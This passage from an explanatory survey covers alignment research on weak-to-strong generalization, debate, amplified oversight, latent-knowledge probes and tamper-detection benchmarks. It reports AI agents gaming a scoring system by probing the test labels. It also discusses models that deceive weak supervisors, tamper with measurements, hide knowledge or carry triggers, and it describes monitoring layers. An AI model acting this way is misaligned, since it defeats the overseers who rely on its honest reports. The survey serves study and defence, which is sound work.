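Burns, Leike and colleagues released code for the experiments, and OpenAI offered $10 million in grants for research on aligning superhuman AI. EleutherAI, a non-profit that studies open models, repeated the language experiments with a 0.5-billion-parameter supervisor and an 8-billion-parameter student. The student beat its supervisor on all 21 datasets where there was room to improve. Adding the confidence term helped on 16 of the 21, but the average gain could have been due to chance. This is consistent with OpenAI's result, since the term had done little in its experiments on models of about this size. EleutherAI also had students relabel their own training data and trained fresh copies on the new labels, but this gave no consistent improvement.

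Later papers found conditions where the effect shrinks or reverses. In *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025), which tests a different training method, a 7-billion-parameter student gained much less from a 1.5-billion-parameter supervisor than from one its own size. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) covers supervisors that label data unlike what they trained on. The student did worse than its supervisor on 11 of 19 kinds of corrupted photograph. This result is worrying because people supervising superhuman AI would also be judging unfamiliar material, though it comes from image classifiers.

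*Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024) argues that strong models may deceive their weak supervisors during weak-to-strong training. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025) warns that a misaligned supervisor could pass its misalignment on to the strong model, but does not test this. Theorists still disagree about why weak-to-strong generalization occurs, and *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists several competing explanations.

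### A PGR of 0.97

The highest PGR claimed so far is 0.97, reached by Anthropic's AI agents in 2026. It comes from one dataset of human preferences between chatbot replies, with a 0.5-billion-parameter supervisor and a 4-billion-parameter student. According to Wen and colleagues, the human researchers tuned four methods for comparison: training on all the weak labels, training on the most confident ones, unsupervised elicitation, and training the student to write critiques that help the supervisor.

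One of the agents' methods, which reached 0.93, searched the student's internal activity for a pattern that separated better replies from worse ones. It gave more weight to examples where this pattern agreed with the supervisor. It then adjusted the student until the student's preference between two replies no longer depended on their order.

The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this effectively let them tune on the test questions. Some agents exploited this by changing their answer to one question and watching whether the score went up, which revealed the correct label. On a coding task, an agent ran the programs to see whether they worked, which made the supervisor unnecessary. Anthropic disqualified the cheating entries it detected.

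Tests on other tasks are therefore better evidence than the 0.97. The agents' best method reached 0.94 on checking maths answers and 0.47 on checking code. Another reached 0.75 on maths but made results on code worse. The method tried on a production version of Claude brought no clear gain, though it had scored 0.78 on the small models. Wen and colleagues think it failed there because the untrained model's preferences between replies were too weak to correct the supervisor's labels. Even the successful searches depended on a score computed from correct answers, which nobody would have when supervising a superhuman model.

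### The worst-case objection

A researcher working to the worst-case standard would ask what happens when the student can predict its supervisor perfectly and copies its mistakes, as ARC's human simulator does. Burns and colleagues cited ARC's report on this point and tested an extreme case. They added the supervisor's verdict to every question, in a sentence that also asked what the student thought, so the student could copy the verdict without effort. Average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary training, and from around 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence term.

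GPT-4's training did little to teach it how small models go wrong, but a superhuman model trained on most of what people have written could be very good at predicting human mistakes. The paper lists this first among the differences between its experiments and the real problem. The method could fail if the model reproduced those mistakes instead of answering correctly.

The confidence term does not remove the difficulty, because it strengthens whatever answer the student already favours. If the AI running ARC's vault leaned towards reporting what people would believe about the diamond, the term would push it further that way. EleutherAI similarly noted that students that repeatedly relabel their own data might settle on whatever is most natural to them, even if it is unrelated to the task.

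A student with a high PGR can also still make the mistakes that matter most. If a supervisor is right 60% of the time, the ceiling is 90% and the student reaches 84%, the PGR is 0.8. The six points between the student and the ceiling could be scattered over harmless questions, or could include every case where someone had tampered with the cameras. EleutherAI concluded that developers would still need a check more reliable than ordinary human supervision to know whether a model had generalised as they wanted.

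Burns and colleagues called their methods "proofs-of-concept" and did not recommend using them in practice. They claimed only to have shown that researchers could now make progress by experiment on supervising models more capable than their supervisors, including on problems such as eliciting latent knowledge. The objection does not refute that claim, but it is more serious for OpenAI's plan to use such methods on an automated researcher. That plan also assumed that pretrained models would not already be deceptive and that concepts such as honesty would come naturally to them. The researchers said these assumptions might be false and needed testing. They also proposed having eight- or nine-year-olds supervise the strongest models, to see whether the models treat human mistakes the way they treat a small model's.

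## Google DeepMind's amplified oversight as a middle course, 2023 to 2026

While Burns and colleagues worked on the student, Google DeepMind's safety researchers mostly tried to improve the supervisor's judgement. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out the company's plan for preventing AI from causing severe harm. They were more hopeful about improving supervision through debate than about learning to control how models generalise. The first author, Rohin Shah, had questioned Christiano in 2021 about his failure stories.

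The team calls this work amplified oversight. Most researchers say "scalable oversight", but that can also mean supervising a very large number of outputs, which is a different problem.

### The judgement of a fully informed person

Shah and colleagues wanted feedback on each output to be as good as a person could give if they understood all of the AI's reasons for producing it and could reflect without limit. Suppose an AI writes a legal contract several thousand pages long. Expert lawyers would need a very long time to check it, but a second AI could point to a few lines that defeat the client's purpose, and a person could quickly judge those. A person who understood all of the first AI's reasons would also know if it had included those lines because they gave the other party a way out.

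This standard is close to what ARC wanted from an honest reporter. If an AI chooses a plan for the vault because the plan will fool the camera, an owner who knew all of the AI's reasons would reject it. The second condition, unlimited reflection, is included because people also misjudge things they understand. For example, raters may prefer longer answers that are no better.

Shah and colleagues did not claim that debate could always meet this standard. They had no method for cases where an AI acts on patterns that nobody can put into words, and they cited ARC's report on eliciting latent knowledge as a reason to think better supervision might not be enough.

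### Other defences, and no sudden jumps

Amplified oversight deals with only one source of misalignment, a training signal that rewards the wrong behaviour. A model trained on a correct signal could still pursue some other goal in unfamiliar situations. Google DeepMind's plan therefore also includes robust training, which relies largely on adversarial training.

If the training methods fail, developers have a second line of defence. They treat the model like an employee who may be working for someone else, limiting what it can access and monitoring what it does. A monitor that uses little compute checks everything and passes suspicious cases to monitors that use more, which could themselves use debate. Shah and colleagues expected their training methods to fail in some cases and planned for this, whereas ARC would reject a method with a known failure case.

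They also assumed that AI capabilities would not jump suddenly if inputs such as computing power and research effort grew gradually. Progress could still be very fast in calendar time, because AI might do much of the research. But developers could test their methods at each step and use one generation of AI, once aligned, to help judge the next. The methods would have to work for the next several increases in scale, and researchers could leave more powerful systems for later.

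This is the plan's largest departure from the worst-case standard. A failure story about a vastly more capable AI does not count against a method that developers will have replaced by then. But if the assumption is wrong, developers may not get the chance to replace the method. Shah and colleagues thought a single leap from chatbots to AI that could do all human work would very likely expose some major problem they had missed. They accepted the risk partly because they found it plausible that powerful AI would arrive by 2030, before methods with stronger theoretical guarantees were ready. They still thought others should invest in such methods.

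Some evidence suggests that small steps matter. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Engels and others that compared oversight methods in four games. At a fixed gap in skill, debate had the highest success rate, but every method did worse as the supervised system grew stronger.

### Debate as a game to design

The team chose debate partly because researchers can study it before superhuman AI exists. They can treat it as a game and ask whether honesty wins at equilibrium, where neither debater can do better by changing strategy alone. If they find a dishonest strategy that wins, they change the rules, much as in ARC's game of builder and breaker. The strongest dishonest strategy found so far is to use obfuscated arguments.

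DeepMind researchers followed their 2023 work on doubly-efficient debate with prover-estimator debate, which addresses obfuscated arguments. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) notes, however, that the guarantee for prover-estimator debate depends on stability assumptions. Experiments are needed to test whether an actual judge can follow a debate well enough for these theoretical results to matter.

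### Debate when the judge can see everything

In most earlier experiments with AI debaters, the judge could not read the story being debated and relied on the debaters for facts. A superhuman AI would also reason better than its judge. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested gaps in both information and reasoning, using weaker language models in place of human judges.

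They used nine sets of two-choice questions. In three sets, only the debaters could read an article containing the evidence. The other six had no hidden information. Five of these covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, and one combined text with images. One very hard science test appeared both with and without a hidden expert explanation. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued in three rounds of debate, or alone as a consultant whom the judge could question. For comparison, each judge also answered the questions without help.

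| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone, article hidden | Debate compared with answering alone, text questions with nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, the weakest | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Slightly better |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No clear difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, the same model as the debaters | Better | Worse |

The middle two rows are the most informative for oversight, because those judges were weaker than the debaters but still somewhat capable. Debate helped them mainly by revealing facts hidden from them, and even then they did better when they could read the article themselves. Debate beat consultancy on all three kinds of task, but Kenton and colleagues acknowledged that a consultant with an assigned answer was probably a weak baseline.

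Kenton and colleagues therefore also looked at cases where the stronger model argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. On text questions with nothing hidden, it chose correctly 84% of the time, so a judge who always agreed would score 84% and catch none of its errors. Judges came close to always agreeing with a consultant, who convinced them about as easily when wrong as when right. In debate, judges rejected many more of the wrong answers, but also some of the right ones. Their overall accuracy was no better than with a consultant, and it was worse on questions with a hidden article. The researchers still saw an advantage for debate, because training on a judge's verdicts reinforces whatever errors the judge accepts.

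Other results were weaker than debate's supporters had hoped. Three rounds of debate were no better than one. Debaters were more persuasive when they picked the most persuasive of four arguments, but judges were not clearly more accurate. Across different models, stronger debaters led to more accurate verdicts, but the effect was smaller than Khan and colleagues had found.

The researchers also read 24 debates in which the strongest judge chose the wrong answer. Twelve were about logic puzzles, and in 11 of these the judge made a logical mistake, often after the honest debater had pointed out the flaw. The other 12 came from a test of common misconceptions. In six of them the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater interpreted it to suit its answer, much like the human debaters at OpenAI who exploited ambiguous claims.

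Better judges might therefore benefit more from the same debates. Developers had trained the judge models to answer questions, and Kenton and colleagues suspected that the models had less training in judging arguments. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) supports this suspicion. If that result holds up, experiments with AI judges understate how much debate would help people.

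Kenton and colleagues also did not train any debaters, although the theory is about what debaters do after training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports an experiment that used reinforcement learning, with an AI judge and a critic who had no assigned side. Debate's main benefit was that it kept the judge from becoming easy to exploit over the course of training, which tests on untrained debaters could not have shown.

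### When AI help misleads the rater

The team also studied human raters on a task that already matters for current models. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people recruited online to judge whether sentences written by Gemini were accurate. More careful raters had already labelled all 1,918 sentences. An AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, took the most common verdict, and measured its confidence by the share of runs that agreed.

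The AI was right 87.7% of the time, and a majority vote of the human raters was right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI only 60.5%. Using human votes for those sentences and the AI's verdicts for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off because it did well on these same sentences, which inflates the result a little, though a range of other cut-offs also gave higher accuracy than the AI alone.

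They then tried nine ways of helping people with the difficult sentences. The table shows the average accuracy of individual raters for some of these methods.

| What raters saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When the AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Significantly worse than with no help |
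| Two AI cases, one for each verdict | No clear change | No clear change |

Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts relied on the AI too much, even though the researchers had warned them that it could be wrong. Quotations alone helped when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. The one-round debate without rebuttals, shown in the last row, did not mislead raters, but they may have ignored it.

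The combined system reached 91.3% when people had quotations to help them with the difficult sentences. Part of the gain over 89.3% may have come from practice, because the team compared these raters with unassisted raters from the first round, and people from earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round, the average unassisted rater scored 82.7% on the full set, up from 75.1%. By then, quotations no longer helped, and showing people the AI's full output with its confidence made them less accurate. Jain and colleagues concluded that developers would have to keep adapting the help as raters improved.

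Dividing the work by confidence also assumes that the AI is unsure when it is wrong. An AI that meant to deceive its raters could give the same false verdict 50 times and so appear confident, and no person would see the sentence. The method is a practical improvement for honest but fallible models, which the experiment was designed to study.

### Towards production

In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar wrote that the team had once favoured conceptual approaches that might work even for superintelligence, and had avoided the immediate priorities of Gemini, Google's main model. By 2026 it was concentrating more on getting its methods into production. Shah and Farquhar thought the AI that would speed up AI research would probably be similar enough to current models for progress on those models to carry over. The team had also helped to build monitors into agents that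 Google uses internally, and to strengthen the Frontier Safety Framework, the company's rules for managing severe risks, now including misalignment.

Amplified oversight was still aimed at superhuman AI, and most of that work was now unpublished experiments on debate. The team had also developed a different approach, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), for cases where the overseer cannot detect cheating. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an AI can gain by taking a harmless-looking step now that lets it cheat later, like the AI in Christiano's story that opened a security hole to corrupt its benchmarks. MONA trains the AI to consider only the immediate reward for each step, which includes the overseer's opinion of how useful the step will be later. Under MONA, the later cheating would not add to the AI's reward for opening the hole.

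The AI can still learn long plans if the overseer can tell what they will lead to. It has no reason to learn a plan whose benefits the overseer cannot foresee, however good the plan is, so the method gives up some performance for safety. That could make the method uncompetitive by ARC's standard.

### How far this is a middle course

The description fits the team's debate research better than its work as a whole. Unlike ARC, Shah and colleagues did not require a method to survive every plausible failure story, and they left open what to do when an AI cannot explain its reasons. On any question where its opponent cannot show the judge the truth, a debater trained to win could still learn to say what the judge would believe, as ARC's human simulator does.

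In return, they have something to test now, and theory helps them interpret the results. In Kenton's logic puzzles, for example, the judge erred on the final step, which the original theory assumed would never happen. Someone who knew the theory could tell which assumption had failed and would start by training the judge or replacing it with a person, while a purely empirical researcher would see only a low score.

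Most of the team's recent debate experiments are unpublished, so outsiders cannot easily tell how much further the team has got. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using such oversight protocols in production.

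## Where theory and experiment met again, 2022 to 2026

Researchers outside Google DeepMind's debate team also brought theory and experiment back together. In 2022, experimenters began testing ARC's problem of latent knowledge on real language models. Theorists looked for debate rules that would not reward the obfuscated arguments that had stalled OpenAI's experiments. Other theorists tried to prove when weak-to-strong training works.

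### Reading knowledge from inside a model

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to find out what a language model knows without relying on human labels or on what the model writes. They described ARC's version of the problem as theoretical and worst-case, and their own as an empirical one they could make progress on with current models. Collin Burns went on to lead OpenAI's weak-to-strong paper a year later.

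Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), starts with a question such as "Are cats mammals?" The researchers give it to the model twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and record the model's internal activity each time. A probe, which is a small classifier that reads this activity, gives each version a probability of being true. Exactly one version is true, so the two probabilities should add up to 1, and neither should sit near a half. Training therefore looks for the probe with the lowest average value of

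loss = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min(p(yes), p(no))².

Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. A probe that always answers 0.5 scores 0 on the first term but 0.25 on the second. Before training, the researchers subtract the average activity for the "Yes" versions from the activity for each one, and do the same for "No", so that the probe can't just detect which word came last.

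Across ten sets of questions and five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct labels. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by putting wrongly answered questions before the real one. Most models were unaffected, but one model's own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's accuracy on it rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. CCS seems to have found knowledge that the model's output no longer reflected. The unfamiliar format may have confused the model more than the false answers did, though, because correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the models. The team knew of no way to test CCS on a model that was actively lying.

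The method depends on the claim that few things inside a model besides truth behave this consistently. In a reply from Google DeepMind, *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that the loss does not favour truth. A probe could, for example, give the "Yes" version of a question 1 and the "No" version 0 when the question has an even number of letters, and the reverse when it doesn't. The two numbers would always add up to 1 and one of them would always be 0, so the loss would be zero. The same is true for any other yes-or-no property of a question.

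The proof shows that such probes exist but not that training will find them, so the team also ran experiments. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. CCS and two simpler methods then did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones, and many of the CCS probes predicted the added word perfectly. In another test, the prompt included a randomly chosen opinion from an expert called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion rather than the tone of the review.

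The second result resembles ARC's human simulator, which reports what a person would believe. Farquhar and colleagues pointed out a less interesting explanation, that the probe had only detected whether Alice's word matched the word at the end of the prompt. A subtler test makes this explanation less likely. In that test, Alice sorted texts by topic and always gave the wrong topic for texts about companies because she disliked capitalism, but she had not yet given an opinion on the text in question. Nearly half of the CCS probes still predicted her wrong answer for companies, although the simpler methods mostly stayed accurate.

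Because the researchers planted these distractions, the experiments don't show how often CCS would fail on ordinary data. The researchers also make a stronger, more general argument. A model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what many different groups believe, and each group's beliefs can be as consistent as the truth, so adding more consistency requirements would not single out what the model itself knows. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes the same difficulty in terms of prominence. Subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the two versions, but the next most prominent difference may not be knowledge either.

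### Models with planted errors

To compare methods fairly, researchers needed models that reliably gave wrong answers even though they had learned the right ones. Mallen and colleagues built 96 of these "quirky" models by training eight language models on each of twelve sets of questions. Each model answers correctly when the name "Alice" appears in the prompt and makes a systematic mistake when "Bob" appears. On addition problems, for instance, the "Bob" mistake is to add one to the first digit of every sum, so the model marks 12 + 34 = 56 as correct.

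The main test imitates ARC's problem of training a reporter on cases people can judge and using it on cases they can't. The researchers trained probes only on Alice's easiest questions, then applied them to Bob's hardest. A probe trained this way could have learned to track either the truth or the model's upcoming output, since the two agree whenever Alice is answering. Probes on the middle layers mostly tracked the truth, while some on later layers tracked the output.

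Mallen and colleagues scored probes by how often they ranked a true statement above a false one, and measured how much of the gap between Bob's and Alice's answers each probe closed. The best probe closed 75% of the gap when trained on labels for Alice's easier questions, and 89% when it also had labels for her harder ones. CCS, which uses no labels, closed 54% when it learned from Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when it learned from all the questions, including Bob's. This weakens the case for unsupervised methods, because their main advantage was supposed to be that they could learn from questions nobody can label.

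The results are encouraging for models that learned to make errors on top of knowledge they already had. But in most experiments, the researchers created Bob by changing only a small number of the network's weights. When they retrained the whole network, the best probe recovered less of the gap. With one of the models, more varied wording also made the truth harder to find. A model that had learned over a long period of training to mislead people might be even harder to read.

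Later work has tried other ways to get models to reveal what they know. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One model, for example, replied in ways that fitted a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. In the techniques that worked best, the researchers wrote the opening words of a reply and let the model continue, which revealed the secret without their having to look inside the model. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes training a second persona within the model to report what the model knows, which is close to ARC's idea of a reporter that shares the predictor's internal calculations.

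### The vault as a computer program

In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023), Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, turned ARC's vault into a dataset. They wrote thousands of short programs in which a list called "vault" starts out containing a diamond. A robber and a protector each change the list. Three measurements then check whether the vault contains something shiny enough, something hard enough, and something that prints as "Diamond".

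In one program, the protector rewrites two of the three checks so that they always pass. The robber then replaces the diamond with a rock of the same hardness, which passes the third. All three measurements therefore indicate that the diamond is present. The detector must distinguish such cases from those where the diamond is still there. It may learn from a trusted set of simple programs, in which no tampering succeeds, and from a larger set in which some tampering succeeds but those cases are not labeled.

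One of the better methods uses cases where the measurements disagree. If two indicate that the diamond is there and one indicates that it isn't, someone has probably tampered with the measurements. Researchers can train a probe to recognize the model's internal activity in those cases, then use it to check for the same signs where all three measurements agree. On the vault programs, this and three other methods beat simple approaches such as training only on the trusted set, but none matched a detector trained on correct labels.

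The team also built three less artificial datasets. In one, GPT-4 wrote stories about an AI that had a profit target and sometimes planned to fool the auditor. The same probe did best there but was far from perfect. In another, the measurements were test cases for a piece of code, and the question was whether the code was correct or merely passed the tests. No method did much better than the simple approaches. This is the most realistic of the four tasks, but Roger and colleagues thought the results were poor mainly because the models could barely predict the measurements.

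A detector that learns from disagreeing measurements needs examples of tampering that fools only some of the sensors. An AI that tampered only when it was sure of fooling every sensor would leave no such examples. The researchers also wrote the tampering themselves instead of training an AI that discovered it.

### Debate between limited debaters

While experimenters tested ARC's problem, theorists worked on obfuscated arguments, whose flaws neither debater can find. The original theorem avoided this problem by assuming that both debaters had unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, by three Google DeepMind researchers including Irving, dropped that assumption for the honest debater.

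In the simplest version, Alice writes out every step of her argument, Bob points to one he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If the argument has T steps, the honest debater needs computing time roughly proportional to T, and the judge needs a fixed number of human judgements however large T is. The honest debater wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

The theorem treats human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers questions such as whether a medical study has a clear flaw. It assumes that the debaters can predict the oracle's answers accurately. People disagree about such questions, so another version uses probabilities. One debater, Alice, might say that 75% of people would find a flaw in a study of caffeine and learning. If the other debater, Bob, challenges her, human raters judge the study, and she wins if the share who find a flaw is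 close enough to 75%.

Small errors in these probabilities could add up over a long argument. The second version therefore assumes a limit, K, on how sensitive the conclusion is. If the probability of every judgement shifts by at most one percentage point, the probability of the final answer shifts by at most K points. The number of human judgements then grows with K² but not with the length of the argument, and the honest side wins at least three times in five, a rate that repeated debates can improve. But even with K at 1, raters would have to judge the disputed step about 20 million times under the published protocol, so it is not yet practical.

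Obfuscated arguments do no harm here because Alice has to write everything out. The theorem works within the restriction that Barnes and Christiano had pointed out, so debate can no longer settle disputes over arguments that nobody could write down in full, which was its original attraction. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies whether a single AI, without an opponent, can give similar guarantees for calculations that call on an oracle.

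### Betting on the weak point

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, tried to keep debates short without letting a debater win through obfuscation. Alice, the prover, still breaks her answer into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, now says how likely each subclaim is to be true instead of having to choose one to attack. Alice then picks a subclaim, bets that Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and breaks that subclaim down in the same way. The process repeats until a human judgement settles the last bet.

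Suppose Alice makes ten claims, one of which is false, and neither side can tell which. In the old game, Bob would probably challenge a true claim and lose. Now he can say that each is 90% likely to be true. If Alice picks one and bets that his figure is too low, she gains 0.1 when the claim is true and loses 0.9 when it is false. Nine gains of 0.1 cancel one loss of 0.9, so on average she gains nothing from an argument whose flaw she can't find. If Alice is honest and knows that all ten claims are true, she gains 0.1 every time.

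Bob could try to cheat by giving low probabilities to claims he knows are true. The stakes rise each round to prevent this. His lies must eventually conflict with his own later probabilities or with the human's judgement, and the honest Alice then wins more than she has lost.

The main theorem has two parts. An honest Alice can beat any Bob if she knows the answer to every subclaim and her argument is stable. Some Bob with only moderately more computing power than a dishonest Alice can keep her average winnings low, whether or not her argument is stable. The researchers derive from these results that if training reaches an equilibrium in which Alice settles on a strategy and Bob adapts to it, she answers nearly all questions correctly.

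Stability limits how fragile an argument may be. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each subclaim has at most probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most probability ρ × ε of being wrong. In the paper's example, the claim is that most studies support a drug, and two-thirds of them do. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are. If an argument has 100 steps that must all be right, a 1% chance of error in each could make an error somewhere certain, so ρ is 100.

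| Version of debate | What Alice must write out | What the honest side needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 2018 | Only the disputed part | Unlimited computing power | Obfuscated arguments can win when debaters are limited |
| Doubly-efficient, 2023 | The whole argument | Time to work through the whole argument | It can't handle arguments too long to write out |
| Prover-estimator, 2025 | Only the disputed part | As prover, a stable argument and the answer to every subclaim. As estimator, moderately more computing power than the prover | It rejects correct arguments that are not stable |

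When the only correct argument is fragile, the game rejects it, because the rules provide no way to tell it from an obfuscated one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues considered this the safer way to fail. Rejecting such arguments could still make the method uncompetitive in fields such as mathematics, where one bad step can ruin a proof. The bound on Bob's computing power contains a factor of 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of subclaims at each step. This factor is 64 with two subclaims but about a billion with ten, so Alice must keep the number of subclaims very small.

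The first version of the paper contained an error in its main theorem, caused by how the paper defined stability. Three of its authors found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 version has the corrected definition.

### From a theorem to a safety case

A developer who wanted to rely on debate would have to show that a real system met the theorem's conditions. That would take what safety engineers call a safety case, a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause significant harm in a particular setting. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body where Irving worked on prover-estimator debate, outlined one in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025). This safety case would have to show that an AI capable of egregiously harmful actions will not pursue them of its own accord.

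The sketch concentrates on low-stakes settings, in which a few bad actions alone can't cause a catastrophe. This restriction suits the theorem, which allows Alice to be wrong on a small share of questions without limiting which ones. Those could include whether to release a dangerous design, so a low error rate would not rule out a catastrophe in a high-stakes setting. The sketch discusses ways to extend the argument to such settings, but also says it is unclear whether debate works between debaters with limited computing power. Prover-estimator debate appeared a month later and partly answers that doubt.

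Even with the theorem, developers would need experiments to find out whether models can find stable arguments for the answers that matter, whether they know the answers to their own subclaims, whether ordinary training gets close to the equilibrium, and whether people judge the last step correctly. The AI judges in Kenton's logic puzzles often misjudged that step, and the 2026 experiment on training with a critic used a different game from the theorem's.

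*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) raises a broader objection to alignment safety cases. AI researchers have mostly written them to justify deploying a system that already exists, while engineers in industries where failures kill people use safety cases throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. The theorem is about training, so a debate-based case could avoid this criticism if developers started it before the model was finished and used it to choose how to train the model.

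### Theorems about weak supervisors

According to one group of theorems, a strong student can beat its weak supervisor because it cannot copy the supervisor exactly. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) cites work relating this gain to "misfit", how far the student's outputs remain from the supervisor's labels after training.

For example, a supervisor might label three photographs of a 10-gram object as 8, 11 and 14 grams. The student recognises that all three show the same object, so it must give them the same weight. The closest it can get to the labels is their average, 11 grams.

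- The supervisor's average squared error is (4 + 1 + 16) / 3 = 7.
- The misfit between the student and the labels is (9 + 0 + 9) / 3 = 6.
- The student's squared error is 1, which is the supervisor's error minus the misfit.

More generally, the student's error is at most the supervisor's error minus the misfit. This holds if the student can give the true answers, if any blend of two sets of answers it can give is also one it can give, and if training finds the closest fit to the supervisor's labels. If the supervisor makes the same mistake every time and labels all three photographs 13, the student can match those labels perfectly, so the misfit is zero and the student gains nothing.

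*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion for yes-or-no labels, assuming that the student gives similar examples the same answer. If the student copies the supervisor's mistake on one photograph, it will also mislabel similar photographs that the supervisor labelled correctly, which raises its training error. Students therefore tend to correct mistakes surrounded by correct labels. But if the supervisor is wrong about a whole region of similar cases, the student can copy those mistakes without raising its training error. In ARC's vault, tampering that no person can detect would form such a region, because people would label every case of it "safe".

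Another approach is to follow training step by step. In *From Linear to Nonlinear*, Oh, Song and Yun (2025) analysed a very simple image network supervising a slightly more complex one, the student. With plenty of data, the student corrects its supervisor's labels early in training, but too much training can make it worse, as OpenAI had seen in its experiments. With little data, the student can fit all the labels, including the wrong ones, and whether it still does well on new images depends on how much data there is. Oh and colleagues noted that most earlier theory covered only abstract settings or even simpler networks, though their own student has only two layers.

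These results describe students that fit labels as closely as they can and are limited by what they can represent or how they learn, so they don't rule out deception. A deceptive model might fit the labels perfectly in training because it understands its supervisors, then behave differently once nobody is checking. The theorems could describe its training accurately without predicting what it does afterwards.

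### How far the two lines have rejoined

Experimenters need to know the right answer to score a method, so they planted the errors, secrets and tampering in these tests. ARC's hardest case involves tampering that no person understands, so nobody can plant it. Better benchmarks can include more known tricks, but they can't answer ARC's old objection that a reporter may only be simulating someone who knows them all.

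The debate theorems have a different gap. They cover only knowledge that an AI can defend by breaking it into claims that a person can eventually judge. A model may be unable to break down what it learned by finding patterns in data, which was Christiano's main reason for giving up on amplification and debate as complete solutions.

Researchers also still disagree about what to do with a partial success. An experimenter can try to improve a probe that recovers 75% of a gap, but ARC would reject the probe if the remaining 25% could include a case of hidden tampering. ARC later adopted a measurable target, but not for reporters.

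## ARC's measurable target, 2025 to 2026

Until 2025, ARC had no benchmark for telling whether its explanations of neural networks were good enough. eregis (2025), in *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center*, recalled that eliciting latent knowledge made philosophical sense but was hard to turn into experiments on existing models. In 2025, ARC adopted a goal that researchers can check on a computer. The goal was to estimate a network's average output by analysing its weights, at least as accurately as one could by running the network on random inputs with the same amount of computation.

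### Estimating how often a model fails

ARC's *Competing with sampling* explains this choice with a simple plan for training a safe model. Developers build a catastrophe detector, perhaps from a group of AI systems that carefully investigate each output. The detector returns 1 for a catastrophic output and 0 otherwise. One training process searches for kinds of input that make catastrophes more likely, while another adjusts the model to make catastrophes less likely on those inputs. The detector may be much slower than the model, so developers can't run it on every output once the model is in use.

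ARC saw two main weaknesses in this plan. The first is that a model smarter than the detector could fool it. The second is that both training processes need to know how often the model fails on a given kind of input, and when failures are rare, random sampling is a very slow way to find out. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gave the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Testers might never see this failure, but it could become common once circumstances change. An even harder failure to sample is a model that misbehaves only when it sees the factors of RSA-2048, which nobody has found. ARC wants to be able to train that behaviour away too.

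The new goal addresses the second weakness. Suppose the detector returns 1 only when an output meets three conditions, and each condition holds for one input in a million. Suppose also that someone who understands the model and the detector knows that the conditions are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

Without this knowledge, developers would need about 10¹⁸ random inputs to estimate the probability. With it, they can estimate each condition separately from about a million inputs, or 3 million in total. Understanding why each condition occurs could reduce that number further.

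This shortcut works only if the conditions are independent. If a single trigger caused all three, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. So a good explanation of the model has to include any such connection.

ARC doesn't expect people to read these explanations, which could be as large as the network itself and written in a formal language that only an algorithm can use. Most other interpretability researchers want a partial account of a network that people can understand, whereas ARC wants a complete one, even if nobody can understand it.

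### The matching sampling principle

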